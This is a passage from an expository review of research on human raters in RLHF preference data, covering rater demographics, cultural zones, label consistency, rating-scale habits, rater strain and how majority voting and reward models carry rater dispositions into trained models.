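OpenAI chose these contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a soft cutoff of 75%. For legal reasons, it couldn't hire by demographic group. The agreement test may have shaped the pool's dispositions more than any trait recorded in the survey. If the researchers tended to be cautious about borderline texts, cautious applicants would have agreed with them more often and been more likely to be hired, which a demographic table would not show.

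The mix of raters can also change quickly within one company. OpenAI's earlier paper *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes raters who were more likely to be White and American.

Anthropic released the comparisons it used to train an early assistant, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) argues that developers should share such data openly. But the public files contain only pairs of conversations and the worker's choice in each pair. They don't show which choices came from the same person, so outsiders can't test whether the workers differed consistently.

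The harmlessness part of that data came from red teaming, in which workers try to provoke harmful answers. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes 324 red-team workers, all in the United States. They were 79% White, close to the national figure, but 66% had a degree, twice the national share. About 50 of them produced about 80% of the attacks. If the attacks were spread evenly among those 50 and evenly among the rest, the 324 workers are statistically equivalent to about 77 people contributing equally. The dispositions of those 50 people therefore affect the data far more than the demographics of the whole group do.

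Other early rater pools were narrow in different ways. All the raters in DeepMind's *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language, and 81% were White. Google's *LaMDA* (2022) reports that its crowdworkers were disproportionately aged 25 to 34 and might not resemble its users. Volunteers built the OpenAssistant dataset, and *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) reports that most of the 270 people who answered a survey announced on the project's Discord channel were men. According to the paper, the survey favoured people who were active on Discord at the time, so its results may not represent the other volunteers.

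Some researchers collect no demographic data about their raters. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback via Large Language Model Multimodal Reward* (2025) instead gives figures for Amazon's Mechanical Turk, such as 75% of workers being in the United States and 16% in India. These figures describe the marketplace as a whole, not the people who did the task.

### Datasets that identify their raters

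PRISM is much more informative because it links each conversation to a profile of the person who rated it, including age, gender, education, religion, ethnicity, countries of birth and residence, and views on how a model should behave. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) notes that the sample is still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and contains only English speakers. The raters disagreed even about whether value alignment was important, with answers averaging 54 on a scale from 0 to 100 and a standard deviation of 26.

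Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues released in 2025, contains almost 200,000 comparisons made in several languages by people in five countries. Few other large preference datasets include raters from several countries.

Datasets that describe their raters are rare. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on disagreement between raters, Xu and Jurgens (2026) cite an earlier review that found information about the raters in only a few datasets with individual labels, though researchers have released more since. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, looked for safety datasets that report both demographics and geography. They found 1,062 candidate records by following citations from well-known datasets and searching the papers of major conferences. Only eight datasets qualified, and none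 had recruited raters to balance culture together with age, gender and ethnicity.

### How much demographics explain

With these eight datasets, Saakyan and colleagues tested how much of the difference between raters their backgrounds explain. They used a mixed-effects model, which starts from the same split of each rating as in the previous section and adds a term for the rater's background:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + \beta^{\top} D_j + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

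As before, $u_i$ is how unsafe people in general find item $i$, and $v_j$ is how severely rater $j$ rates in general. $D_j$ lists the rater's age group, gender and, where available, ethnicity, and $\beta$ gives the effect of each. The model treats $u_i$ and $v_j$ as random draws from bell curves and estimates how wide each one is.

Saakyan and colleagues first fitted the model without the demographic terms $D_j$ to estimate the rater-level variance, which is the variance of $v_j$. They then added demographics and measured how much this variance fell. If older raters are more severe, for example, adding age would explain some of the variance previously attributed to unexplained differences between individuals. They also tested whether adding demographics improved the model's fit more than would be expected by chance.

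Saakyan and colleagues did the same with cultural zones, which come from a map of the world's countries by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. The map has two axes, one from traditional to secular values and one from survival to self-expression values. Zones are groups of countries with similar values and history, so the Philippines belongs to the Latin American zone. Where possible, they assigned raters to zones by country of birth or longest residence, because recent immigrants may not share the values of their new country and raters with several nationalities may report the one that brings the best-paid work.

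In the table, an asterisk marks an effect that was not statistically significant. The last column is explained further below.

| Dataset | What people rated | Raters | Rater-level variance explained by demographics | Explained by cultural zone | Items unsafe to one cultural quadrant only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | AI-generated images | 636 | 8.9% | 2.6% | 13.9% |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI-generated images | 379 | 4.4%* | 18.4% | – |
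| PRISM | Chatbot conversations | 1,303 | 2.7% | 1.4% | – |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 119 | 7.4% | 7.6% | 13.1% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | 10.5%* | 1.7%* | 11.1% |
| D3 | Offensive comments | 4,309 | 0.8% | 5.2% | 10.9% |
| CREHate | Hate speech | 1,039 | 5.6% | 0.4%* | 11.1% |
| Severity | Types of harmful content | 1,416 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 3.0% |

On average, demographics reduced rater-level variance by 5.25% and cultural zone reduced it by 5.08%. When Saakyan and colleagues added zones to a model that already included demographics, the fit improved significantly in six of the eight datasets, and rater-level variance fell by a further 4.64% on average. In DIVE, the effect of culture disappeared once the model included demographics.

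Without CulturalFrames, the average for culture falls from 5.08% to 3.2%. In that dataset, raters from each culture judged their own set of images, so the model can't separate differences between raters from differences between images. PRISM has a similar problem because each person rated their own conversations. If older people ask about health more often, an apparent effect of age on ratings might come from the questions.

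Even a 5% reduction in the variance between raters is small. If raters' general severity has a standard deviation of 10 points on a 100-point scale, knowing a rater's age, gender and ethnicity would reduce the uncertainty about that rater's severity to about 9.7 points. The effect is even smaller as a share of all variation in ratings. Consistent differences between raters made up roughly 14% to 40% of the total in the two large studies in the previous section, so 5% of those differences is between 0.7% and 2% of the total.

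The result also provides little evidence about preference labels, because all eight datasets contain ratings of single items and $v_j$ is a rater's general severity, which cancels out when the same person compares two answers.

### Items that only one group judges unsafe

Saakyan and colleagues also looked for items on which cultures disagree. They divided countries into four quadrants, according to which half of each axis a country falls in. They counted an item as culturally sensitive if a majority would probably judge it unsafe in exactly one quadrant. A developer who recruited nobody from that quadrant would wrongly mark the item as safe.

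For each quadrant $q$, they calculated the probability $H_q$ that more than half of its people would call the item unsafe. The calculation starts by treating every possible unsafe rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the ratings. The score of the item for that quadrant is

$$S_q = H_q \prod_{q' \neq q} (1 - H_{q'})$$

which is the probability that a majority in this quadrant, and in no other, would call it unsafe. One comment in D3 expresses disgust at how slowly the Roman Catholic Church is changing. None of the eight raters from secular, self-expression countries found it offensive, but all five from traditional, self-expression countries did. This gives $H$ values of 0.002 and 0.98, and a score of about 0.98.

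About 10% of items in most datasets counted as culturally sensitive at a threshold of 0.5, and about 3% at a threshold of 0.7. Saakyan and colleagues chose the lower threshold because they consider it harmful to miss unsafe content, and they describe the results as a rough estimate.

Chance could account for a good part of the 10%, because the method includes quadrants with as few as three raters. Suppose an item divides people evenly in every culture, so there is no cultural difference, and three people from each of two quadrants rate it. The item passes the 0.5 threshold if the "unsafe" votes in the two quadrants are 3–1, 2–0 or 3–0 in either direction, which happens 22% of the time. It passes the 0.7 threshold only if they are 3–0, which happens 3% of the time. More raters would help with items on which most people agree, but not with items that divide every culture evenly. Randomly reassigning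 raters to quadrants would show how many items would be flagged by chance alone.

If raters in one quadrant are slightly stricter about everything, many borderline items will cross the halfway mark there, even if those raters rank the items in the same order as everyone else. The 10% is therefore relevant to a safety filter, which has to draw a line between safe and unsafe, but it is a poor guide to how often raters from two cultures would choose different answers.

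### What the cultural map can show about trust

The survival and self-expression axis looks relevant to interpersonal trust. Inglehart and Welzel built it from five World Values Survey questions, including the standard one on trust. The other four are about happiness, signing petitions, the acceptability of homosexuality, and whether economic and physical security should take priority over self-expression. Countries where more people trust others score closer to the self-expression end.

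A country's position on this axis significantly predicted ratings in five of the eight datasets. Raters from survival-oriented countries were also more often the only ones to call an item unsafe. In the six datasets where Saakyan and colleagues could make the comparison, the only quadrant that objected was on the survival side for 65% of culturally sensitive items. We would expect this if distrustful people judged content more strictly.

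Trust is only one of the five questions behind the survival and self-expression score, and attitudes to homosexuality, another of the five, could easily explain a difference in ratings of comments about sex or gender. All the raters in DICES-990 lived in the United States or India, which are on opposite sides of both axes. Any difference between the two countries therefore fits either axis equally well, and the two axes explained exactly the same 7.6%. In PRISM, the dataset closest to ordinary chatbot use, the survival and self-expression score alone explained no significant variation (p = 0.74).

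The more basic problem is that every rater from a country gets the same score, whether that person trusts everyone or no one. Inferring something about individuals from group averages is called the ecological fallacy. In an invented example, 30% of people in country A are trusting. Trusting raters there call an item unsafe 55% of the time, and distrustful raters 50%. In country B, 60% of people are trusting, and the figures are 35% and 30%. Overall, raters call the item unsafe 51.5% of the time in A and 33% in B. Someone who saw only the country averages would conclude that trusting people are more lenient, but in both countries they are stricter.

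The evidence on the axis therefore doesn't show whether trust makes individual raters more lenient, makes them stricter or has no effect. A study that asks raters about their own trust is still needed, especially since trust varies far more within countries than between them.

### Predicting individual raters

If demographics reveal how a person judges texts, adding them to a model should improve its predictions of that person's ratings. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested this on toxic comments by adding components for demographic groups to models that predicted individual raters' labels, and found no significant improvement.

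*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, using 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people in the United States. They rated how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. The researchers trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating from the text alone, from the text plus the rater's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus an arbitrary ID number for the rater.

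When the model had seen other ratings by the same people, demographics improved its predictions a little, and each rater's ID number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID number made no real difference. Demographics were almost useless for people whose ratings the model had never seen.

Demographics helped with familiar raters because they let the model recognise individuals, and it learned almost nothing about how demographic groups rate texts. Orlikowski and colleagues compared raters who had a unique combination of characteristics with raters who shared theirs with others, and found that nearly all the improvement came from the unique combinations. If a pool contains only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would, so the model can learn her personal habits from it.

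Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) disagree, arguing in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* that earlier studies used too few characteristics. They combined education, political ideology, age, gender, race, sexuality and other traits. Their best model scored 0.725 at predicting individual judgements of hate speech and 0.645 for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. In their main comparison, models without demographics scored at most 0.608 and 0.543.

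These gains look much smaller next to the study's additional results. With a different text encoder, a simple model given no information about the raters scored 0.702 for hate speech and 0.613 for toxicity. The models that used demographics beat the best text-only model by only about two or three hundredths. Zhang and Çöltekin also kept texts separate between training and testing, but not people. Of the 2,263 raters in the hate speech test, at most one was absent from the training data. With so many characteristics, many combinations are probably unique, so the model may again have learned to identify individuals. In the toxicity data, about a third of the test raters were new, but the published score combines them with raters from the training data. A separate score for new raters would help settle the disagreement.

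Demographics may still matter for some texts. Xu and Jurgens describe studies in which raters' gender, race or politics affected their judgements of hate speech and toxicity. They also describe studies in which demographics did not explain disagreement about less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar. A question about painkillers is probably closer to these less charged tasks, although nobody has tested this directly.

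### Choices between a cautious and an impulsive action

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied choices instead of ratings. They had 550 people judge 2,262 everyday dilemmas, with ten people per dilemma. Each dilemma offered two actions, one of which expressed empathy, assertiveness, emotional control or impulsiveness. In one, a cheap trip to Iceland will sell out in five minutes, and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten raters preferred to wait.

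The impulsiveness dilemmas are the most relevant to risk tolerance. The share of choices that favoured the impulsive action was nearly the same in every group:

| Group | Share favouring the impulsive action |
|---|---|
| Women | 42% |
| Men | 42% |
| Aged 18–34 | 43% |
| Aged 35–44 | 42% |
| Aged 45–54 | 42% |
| Aged 55 and over | 41% |
| United States | 41% |
| England | 43% |
| Other nationalities | 43% |

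Results for the other traits were similar, with a few exceptions. Raters under 35 chose the empathetic action 47% of the time, compared with 41% or 42% in the older groups.

This is compatible with the finding that women are less willing than men to take risks in almost every country, because even if risk tolerance affects these choices, the difference between the sexes should be tiny. If women are a quarter of a standard deviation lower in risk tolerance, and risk tolerance correlates at 0.13 with choosing the bolder option, as Fish and colleagues found, women would choose the impulsive action only about one percentage point less often than men. With around 3,000 judgements from each sex, the study couldn't reliably detect a gap that small.

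Similar averages across groups don't show that raters' dispositions are unimportant. Taubenfeld and colleagues didn't measure the raters' impulsiveness, and individuals within each group may have differed widely. Averaging over hundreds of dilemmas could also hide groups that are bolder about money but more careful about health. Most of the raters were American or British, so the study provides little evidence about differences between distant cultures.

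### How good a proxy demographics are

Demographics predict an individual rater's dispositions poorly. In the 76-country survey by Falk and colleagues, country accounted for 9% of the variation in risk taking, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.3. If risk tolerance follows a bell curve, a developer who used country to guess whether a rater was above or below average would be right about 60% of the time. Within rich countries, a similar guess about trust, based on the ten personal characteristics that explained 1.3% of the differences in trust games, would be right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A single self-report question about risk, with the typical reliability of 0.61, would correctly classify about 78% of raters on the trait it measures.

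Demographic differences in ratings are not good evidence of differences in caution either. If country affected ratings only through risk tolerance, its correlation with ratings would be about 0.04, the product of its correlation with risk taking (0.3) and the correlation Fish and colleagues found between risk tolerance and preferences (0.13). That would explain less than 0.2% of the variance between raters, whereas cultural zones explained 3% to 5%. This estimate is rough because Fish and colleagues studied choices between pieces of advice, not ratings of harm. Still, most of the differences between countries probably come from something else, such as values, language or how people use a rating scale.

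Country is more useful for predicting the average of a large pool, such as how far average trust would drop if a developer moved its rating work from North America to sub-Saharan Africa. But such a prediction assumes that the new raters are typical of their region, and people who sign up to rate AI answers may not be typical of any region. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) used a sample of Americans whose gender, age and political party closely matched those of US adults, but the participants were still more optimistic about AI than the public. If people who are more optimistic about AI also trust it more, a pool can match the population's demographics and still be unusually ready to believe a model's answers.

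## Whether raters' differences are stable traits, passing states or noise

Suppose Ana and Ben score the same 20 hedged answers for helpfulness, and Ana's scores are much higher. She may be more cautious than Ben. She may instead give high scores to everything, or take "helpful" to mean safe to follow while Ben takes it to mean informative. She may have spent the morning reading messages about suicide, which could make her want more caution today than she would next week. Or neither may have a real opinion about these answers, and the gap may be due to chance.

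A developer can tell these explanations apart by collecting the judgements again, changing one thing each time. The gap between Ana and Ben should then change or persist as follows.

| Reason for the gap | Repeat later that day | Repeat weeks later | Choose between hedged and direct answers instead of scoring | Define "helpful" exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |
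| Habit of using the scale | Remains | Remains | Disappears | Remains |
| Different reading of "helpful" | Remains | Remains | Remains | Shrinks |
| Passing state | Remains | Fades | Remains | Remains |
| No opinion | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears |

A gap that remains after all four changes could still come from values or medical knowledge. To attribute it to caution, the developer also needs a separate measure of risk tolerance that predicts the gap.

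Chance alone makes some raters look as if they have a strong leaning. If 40 raters each decided 20 comparisons by coin toss, we would expect about two to choose the hedged answer at least 14 times and about two to choose it six times or fewer.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether labels reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave unrelated answers. An answer from someone with no underlying opinion is called a non-attitude. A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so it can change with the wording or the setting. Unlike a non-attitude, it still contains some information about what the rater prefers, because a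 rater who would choose A on three occasions out of four has a weak preference for A.

### How often raters repeat their choices

The most direct evidence on preference labels comes from a small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Ten people compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, and judged 75 of the pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of cases. They were more consistent when they had first called an answer much better (74%) than when they had called it slightly better (59%), but with so few pairs this difference could be due to chance.

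If we ignore ties, a rater who picks the answer they prefer with probability $p$ will repeat a choice with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. A repeat rate of 68% corresponds to $p = 0.8$, so these raters behaved roughly like people who pick the answer they prefer four times out of five. Their choices were far from random, but a single label from such a rater is weak evidence of what they want.

Raters can be much more consistent when the question is less personal. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two answers were, then rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order. No repeated rating differed from the original by more than one point on a five-point scale.

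Raters' answers also depend on how a developer asks for them. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people talk to four models, then rank them and score them from 0 to 100. The model with the highest score also ranked first only 69% of the time, although people gave both judgements within minutes of each other.

How raters read the answers may reveal weak preferences without a retest. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports that raters who went back and forth between two answers at least twice were more likely to disagree with other raters, and interprets this as indecision.

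### Repeated scores in PRISM

In PRISM, some people scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges scored by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Of these pairs, 136 were inconsistent. In 44 of the inconsistent pairs, the prompt, answer and model were identical, and the scores differed by 35 points on average. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

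Ghafouri and colleagues then sorted the 44 cases by hand:

- They classed 25 as non-attitudes, mostly greetings, thanks and simple facts, because they could see no basis for a preference.
- In 14 they saw constructed preferences. One rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one could find either balanced or evasive.
- Four looked like mistakes, such as a score of 91 for an answer that only repeated the prompt.
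- One seemed to be a real but unsettled opinion about a political statement.

This sorting is weak evidence of how common non-attitudes are, because all 44 cases came from pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues had selected for being inconsistent. All 18 cases with greetings and similar small talk were classified as non-attitudes, partly because the type of content was one of the criteria.

The scores may also have changed because raters saw the same answer next to different alternatives. Kirk and colleagues report that PRISM raters scored the opening answers of up to four models side by side. A rater with stable preferences might give a plain greeting 100 next to three worse ones and 50 next to a warmer one. A preference label would still record those preferences correctly.

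Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with 136 out of 683. The 56% probably comes from a larger set in their robustness checks, where 55% of about 44,000 pairs were inconsistent. If that set includes different models' answers to the same prompt, many of the inconsistencies may only mean that one answer was better than the other.

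### Wording and variability in PluriHarms

PluriHarms has no repeated items, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores for seven pairs of similar requests. Three pairs asked for the same thing in different words. On these, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. In the other four pairs, one request was meant to be clearly worse, such as a request for a more graphic story about cruelty to a cat. Raters scored the worse request more than 15 points lower than the other in 8% of cases.

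A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and raters may have had reasons to disagree with those decisions. Two requests asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one rater scored them 100 and 0. But the average scores also differed, at 80 and 65. Raters may have found the request with the higher average more dangerous because it tells the operator to ignore alarms, while the other is phrased technically.

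The results about harm verdicts rely on a different measure. Three language models sorted the requests into themes such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater $a$ and theme $t$, Ghafouri and colleagues divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected in a random set of the same rater's scores:

$$\text{Inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_a^{\text{rand}}(t)\big]}$$

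A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across all requests, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Most raters had ratios below 1. The less consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and across raters the ratio correlated at −0.65 with average harm score. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes harm judgements more permissive rather than adding random noise.

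However, this ratio can be high even for a rater who never changes their mind. For example, a theme might contain five requests whose harmfulness everyone puts at 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. A strict rater gives 100 to anything above 35, a lenient rater gives 100 to anything above 65, and both give 0 to the rest. The strict rater scores all five requests 100, so the variance and the ratio are both zero. The lenient rater scores them 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100, a variance of 2,400. If two fifths of that rater's scores on all requests are 100 and the rest are 0, the random variance is also 2,400 and the ratio is 1. Yet both raters follow a fixed rule, and each would give the same scores again next month.

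This could explain much of the correlation of −0.65. A request gets a theme only if it clearly relates to a kind of harm, so requests with themes are probably more harmful than average. Strict raters would score nearly all of them high and so look consistent. The ratio would then partly measure strictness, which may itself be a stable trait. A developer who removed "inconsistent" raters would be removing lenient ones.

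### What removing inconsistent raters changes

Ghafouri and colleagues overstate the effect of filtering out highly inconsistent raters when they say it flips the majority harm verdict for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by 13.2 points. The 13.2 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the pool, so keeping only the more consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

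The 18.6% comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the score was above 50. Compared with drawing from the whole pool, drawing all five from the more consistent half changed the result for 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing all five from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The published percentage seems to add these two counts together. Filtering out the less consistent half would change about 11% of results.

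Some verdicts would flip even if the developer removed raters at random, because PluriHarms deliberately contains many borderline requests. If 52 of 100 raters call a request harmful, a random half of them will lean the other way about a third of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many verdicts random removal would flip, and they leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

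### Why traits that don't predict inconsistency can still affect labels

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether personal characteristics predict which raters will be inconsistent. They fitted a mixed-effects model to 2,216 ratios from 97 PluriHarms raters, with 14 characteristics including age, education, politics and the three psychological factors. None had a significant effect, and they found only negligible effects in a similar analysis of PRISM. They conclude that simple screening by personal characteristics would not work.

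These regressions predict how much a rater's scores vary, not which answers the rater favours. If every cautious rater always chose the hedged answer and every risk-tolerant rater always chose the direct one, risk tolerance would determine every label but couldn't predict inconsistency, because no rater would be inconsistent.

The regressions are also too imprecise to rule out moderate effects on inconsistency itself. Women's ratios were 0.044 higher than men's, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.09. The differences between raters that the regressions leave unexplained have a standard deviation of 0.09, so the true gap could be as large as one standard deviation.

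A trait could affect strictness without showing up in these results. If a trait correlates at 0.2 with strictness, and strictness correlates at −0.65 with the inconsistency ratio, the trait's correlation with the ratio would be about −0.13. A sample of 97 raters would usually be too small to detect that. Neither dataset measures risk tolerance or interpersonal trust.

### Habits of using a scale

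People use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), raters scored the visual appeal of images from 1 to 5. One rater used the two extreme scores 10% of the time and another 81%. Raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. When raters compared two images instead, they agreed more closely with the group, although some never declared a tie and others declared one in a quarter of cases.

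Comparing two answers cancels out a rater's general leniency, which affects both equally. Any other habit that keeps answers in the same order, such as avoiding extreme scores, also leaves the rater's favourite unchanged, or at worst creates a tie.

Statistical models can describe these habits but not explain them. *VetScore* (2026) uses a Rasch model, a standard tool from educational testing, on ratings of how harmful claims about animal health could be. For rater $a$ and claim $n$,

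$$\ln\frac{P_a(k)}{P_a(k-1)} = \theta_n - \tau_{a,k}$$

where $\theta_n$ is the claim's potential for harm and $\tau_{a,k}$ is the level of harm at which this rater becomes more likely to give score $k$ than the score below it. *VetScore* interprets low thresholds as sensitivity to harm. But a rater who sees ordinary danger and simply likes high numbers would have the same thresholds, so the interpretation needs support from outside the scores.

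In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) examined how demographic groups rate AI-generated images on a harm scale from 0 to 4. For each group, they calculated the share of images at each score that trained experts had called unsafe. If a group's scores track severity as the experts see it, this share should rise with every step. Among East Asian raters it did not rise consistently between 1 and 3. East Asian and Latinx groups did worst on this measure, yet they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as everyone else. For such raters, a score of 3 rather than 1 is weak evidence that an image is more severe under the experts' guidelines.

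Scale habits probably don't explain all of this. When Mishra and colleagues used the other crowd raters' judgement as the standard instead of the experts', Black raters' scores matched it least. A scale habit alone, such as treating 1, 2 and 3 as interchangeable, should give much the same results with either standard. The results changed with the standard, which suggests that the groups also differ in what they consider severe.

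### Patterns that persist from item to item

Even when single labels are noisy, a rater's overall pattern can be recognisable. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four people who had judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each decision. They tested whether a classifier could identify the person from judgements of sentences it had not seen in training. It was right 57% of the time when given one judgement and its explanation, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96% of the time when given the average of 50.

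The arithmetic of averages explains the jump. If lasting differences between raters make up a share $\rho$ of the variance in single scores, and the rest is independent from item to item, their share in an average of $n$ scores is

$$\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.15$, close to the estimate for PluriHarms, differences between raters account for 15% of the variance in single scores and 90% of the variance in averages of 50 scores. A reward model trained on thousands of labels per rater would therefore pick up differences that are too small to detect in a single label.

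In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, though, much of the recognisable pattern may be writing style. Some people wrote longer explanations or used "I" more often, and preference labels don't show either difference. But the four people also differed in how often they chose each label.

Patterns across items also don't show how long a difference lasts. Kirk and colleagues have the longest follow-up, because all their participants had taken part in PRISM two years earlier. When participants were shown the description they wrote in 2023 of how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This figure may overstate stability, because people tend to agree with statements they know they wrote.

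Their choices between models are a harder test. They chose among four models, including one that had learned from their own PRISM ratings and one that had learned from everyone's. They picked the personal model 32% of the time and the pooled model 28%, and scored the personal one only 1.5 points higher out of 100. Either raters mostly wanted the same things, or about 45 old ratings per person were too few to learn how they differed.

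### Strain and shared working conditions

Most studies of raters treat severity as fixed for the whole session. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that raters may become stricter or more lenient as they work, and that each rating may depend on earlier ones. According to *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), no earlier work had examined how time on task affects preference labels.

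Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful working conditions could shift labels in a consistent direction. They add the rater's state $s$ to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$p_s(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y \mid s) - r(x,y' \mid s)\big)$$

The same person can now prefer different answers when rested and when distressed. The reward model doesn't see $s$, so it learns from the average over all states in the data. If a fraction $f$ of labels comes from strained raters, and strain changes the probability of choosing $y$ by $\delta$, this average is

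$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

where $p_0$ is the probability without strain. With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, and the fitted score gap is 0.12 points. With the penalty of 0.1 from the earlier calculations, the trained model would give the favoured answer 77% of the time instead of 50%. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Averaging over more raters does not remove the shift, even if they work independently, because strain pushes their labels in the same direction. Shared working conditions make this more likely, since raters at one company may see the same distressing material under the same quotas. These conditions also make raters' errors correlated. If raters work in groups of 200 and their labels correlate at 0.1 within a group, 1,000 raters provide as much information as about 48 independent ones. This correlation makes estimates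 less precise but does not itself change the average.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that strained raters favour answers that validate the user's feelings immediately and delay practical advice. They make five predictions:

- Raters' preference for unconditional validation grows with the amount of distressing content they have seen.
- Trained models show this style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
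- Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on prompts about trauma.
- Affected models validate more and redirect less when a user is in distress.
- On borderline prompts, such as those hinting at suicide, affected models offer support more often and refuse less.

The paper contains no data, and its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, not preference labelling. Only one of its five predictions, the one about exposure, is directly about raters, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. The other four are about models, which could be warm because their developers wanted them to be. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, since months of reading about abuse might instead leave a rater numb and impatient with emotional language.

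The chatbot experiment by Munir and colleagues and the driving experiment by Dandekar and colleagues suggest that a recent experience can shift judgements. But neither experiment measured how long the effect lasted or involved workers under sustained strain.

To separate traits from states, a developer could have the same raters compare hedged and direct answers in two sessions several weeks apart. Suppose the share of hedged answers each rater chooses correlates at 0.6 between the two halves of one session, but only at 0.4 between half of that session and an equally long part of the later one. About two thirds of the consistent differences between raters would then be lasting, and a third would be specific to the day. Long-term strain would still look like a trait, because a rater who moderates violent content for months would be in a similar state both times. To detect it, the developer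 would have to randomly assign raters to distressing or neutral work between the sessions and check whether the two groups' choices diverge.

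## Whether raters' dispositions reach the trained model

A lasting difference between raters affects users only if it changes how the trained model behaves. For example, cautious raters would have to choose hedged answers more often, the reward model would have to learn this preference from their labels, and the language model would have to hedge more as a result. The best evidence for the first step is the correlation of 0.13 that Fish and colleagues found between risk tolerance and a preference for bolder advice. Researchers have tested the later steps separately, using biased labels, adjustable rewards and a simulated gambler. None of the experiments below measures a disposition in real raters and then traces its effect through to a trained model.

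### From labels to the reward model

Reward models readily learn a consistent bias. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) found that standard reward models largely reproduced a gender bias in preference labels. A preference for hedged answers should be no harder to learn, because hedging is visible in the text.

Reward models are much worse at learning when raters disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people judged every pair of answers. In 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, raters preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models and compared their scores on 500 new pairs from each dataset. One model trained on the raters' combined scores in HelpSteer2 gave the following average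 gaps between the scores of the two answers.

| Raters' judgements of the pair | Average score gap |
|---|---|
| No rater opposed the majority's choice | 1.57 |
| Raters preferred different answers | 1.22 |
| Raters strongly preferred different answers | 1.34 |
| Most raters called it a tie | 0.86 |

The gap between the two responses' reward scores was 85% as large on pairs that strongly divided raters as on pairs where they agreed. Training on every individual judgement made the gaps smaller, but Zhang and colleagues report that contested pairs still looked much like agreed ones. Skywork, a larger reward model they tested, gave the response it scored higher a 76% chance of winning even on pairs that most raters had called ties, compared with 84% on agreed pairs. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

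One cause is the common practice of keeping only the majority's choice. Take the earlier pool in which 75% of raters are cautious and 61.6% of labels favour the hedged answer. If three raters drawn at random judge each pair and the developer keeps the majority's choice, the hedged answer wins

$$0.616^3 + 3 \times 0.616^2 \times 0.384 = 0.671$$

of the pairs. The fitted score gap rises from 0.47 to 0.71, although the raters haven't changed. Majority voting therefore strengthens whichever disposition is more common in the pool and hides the other.

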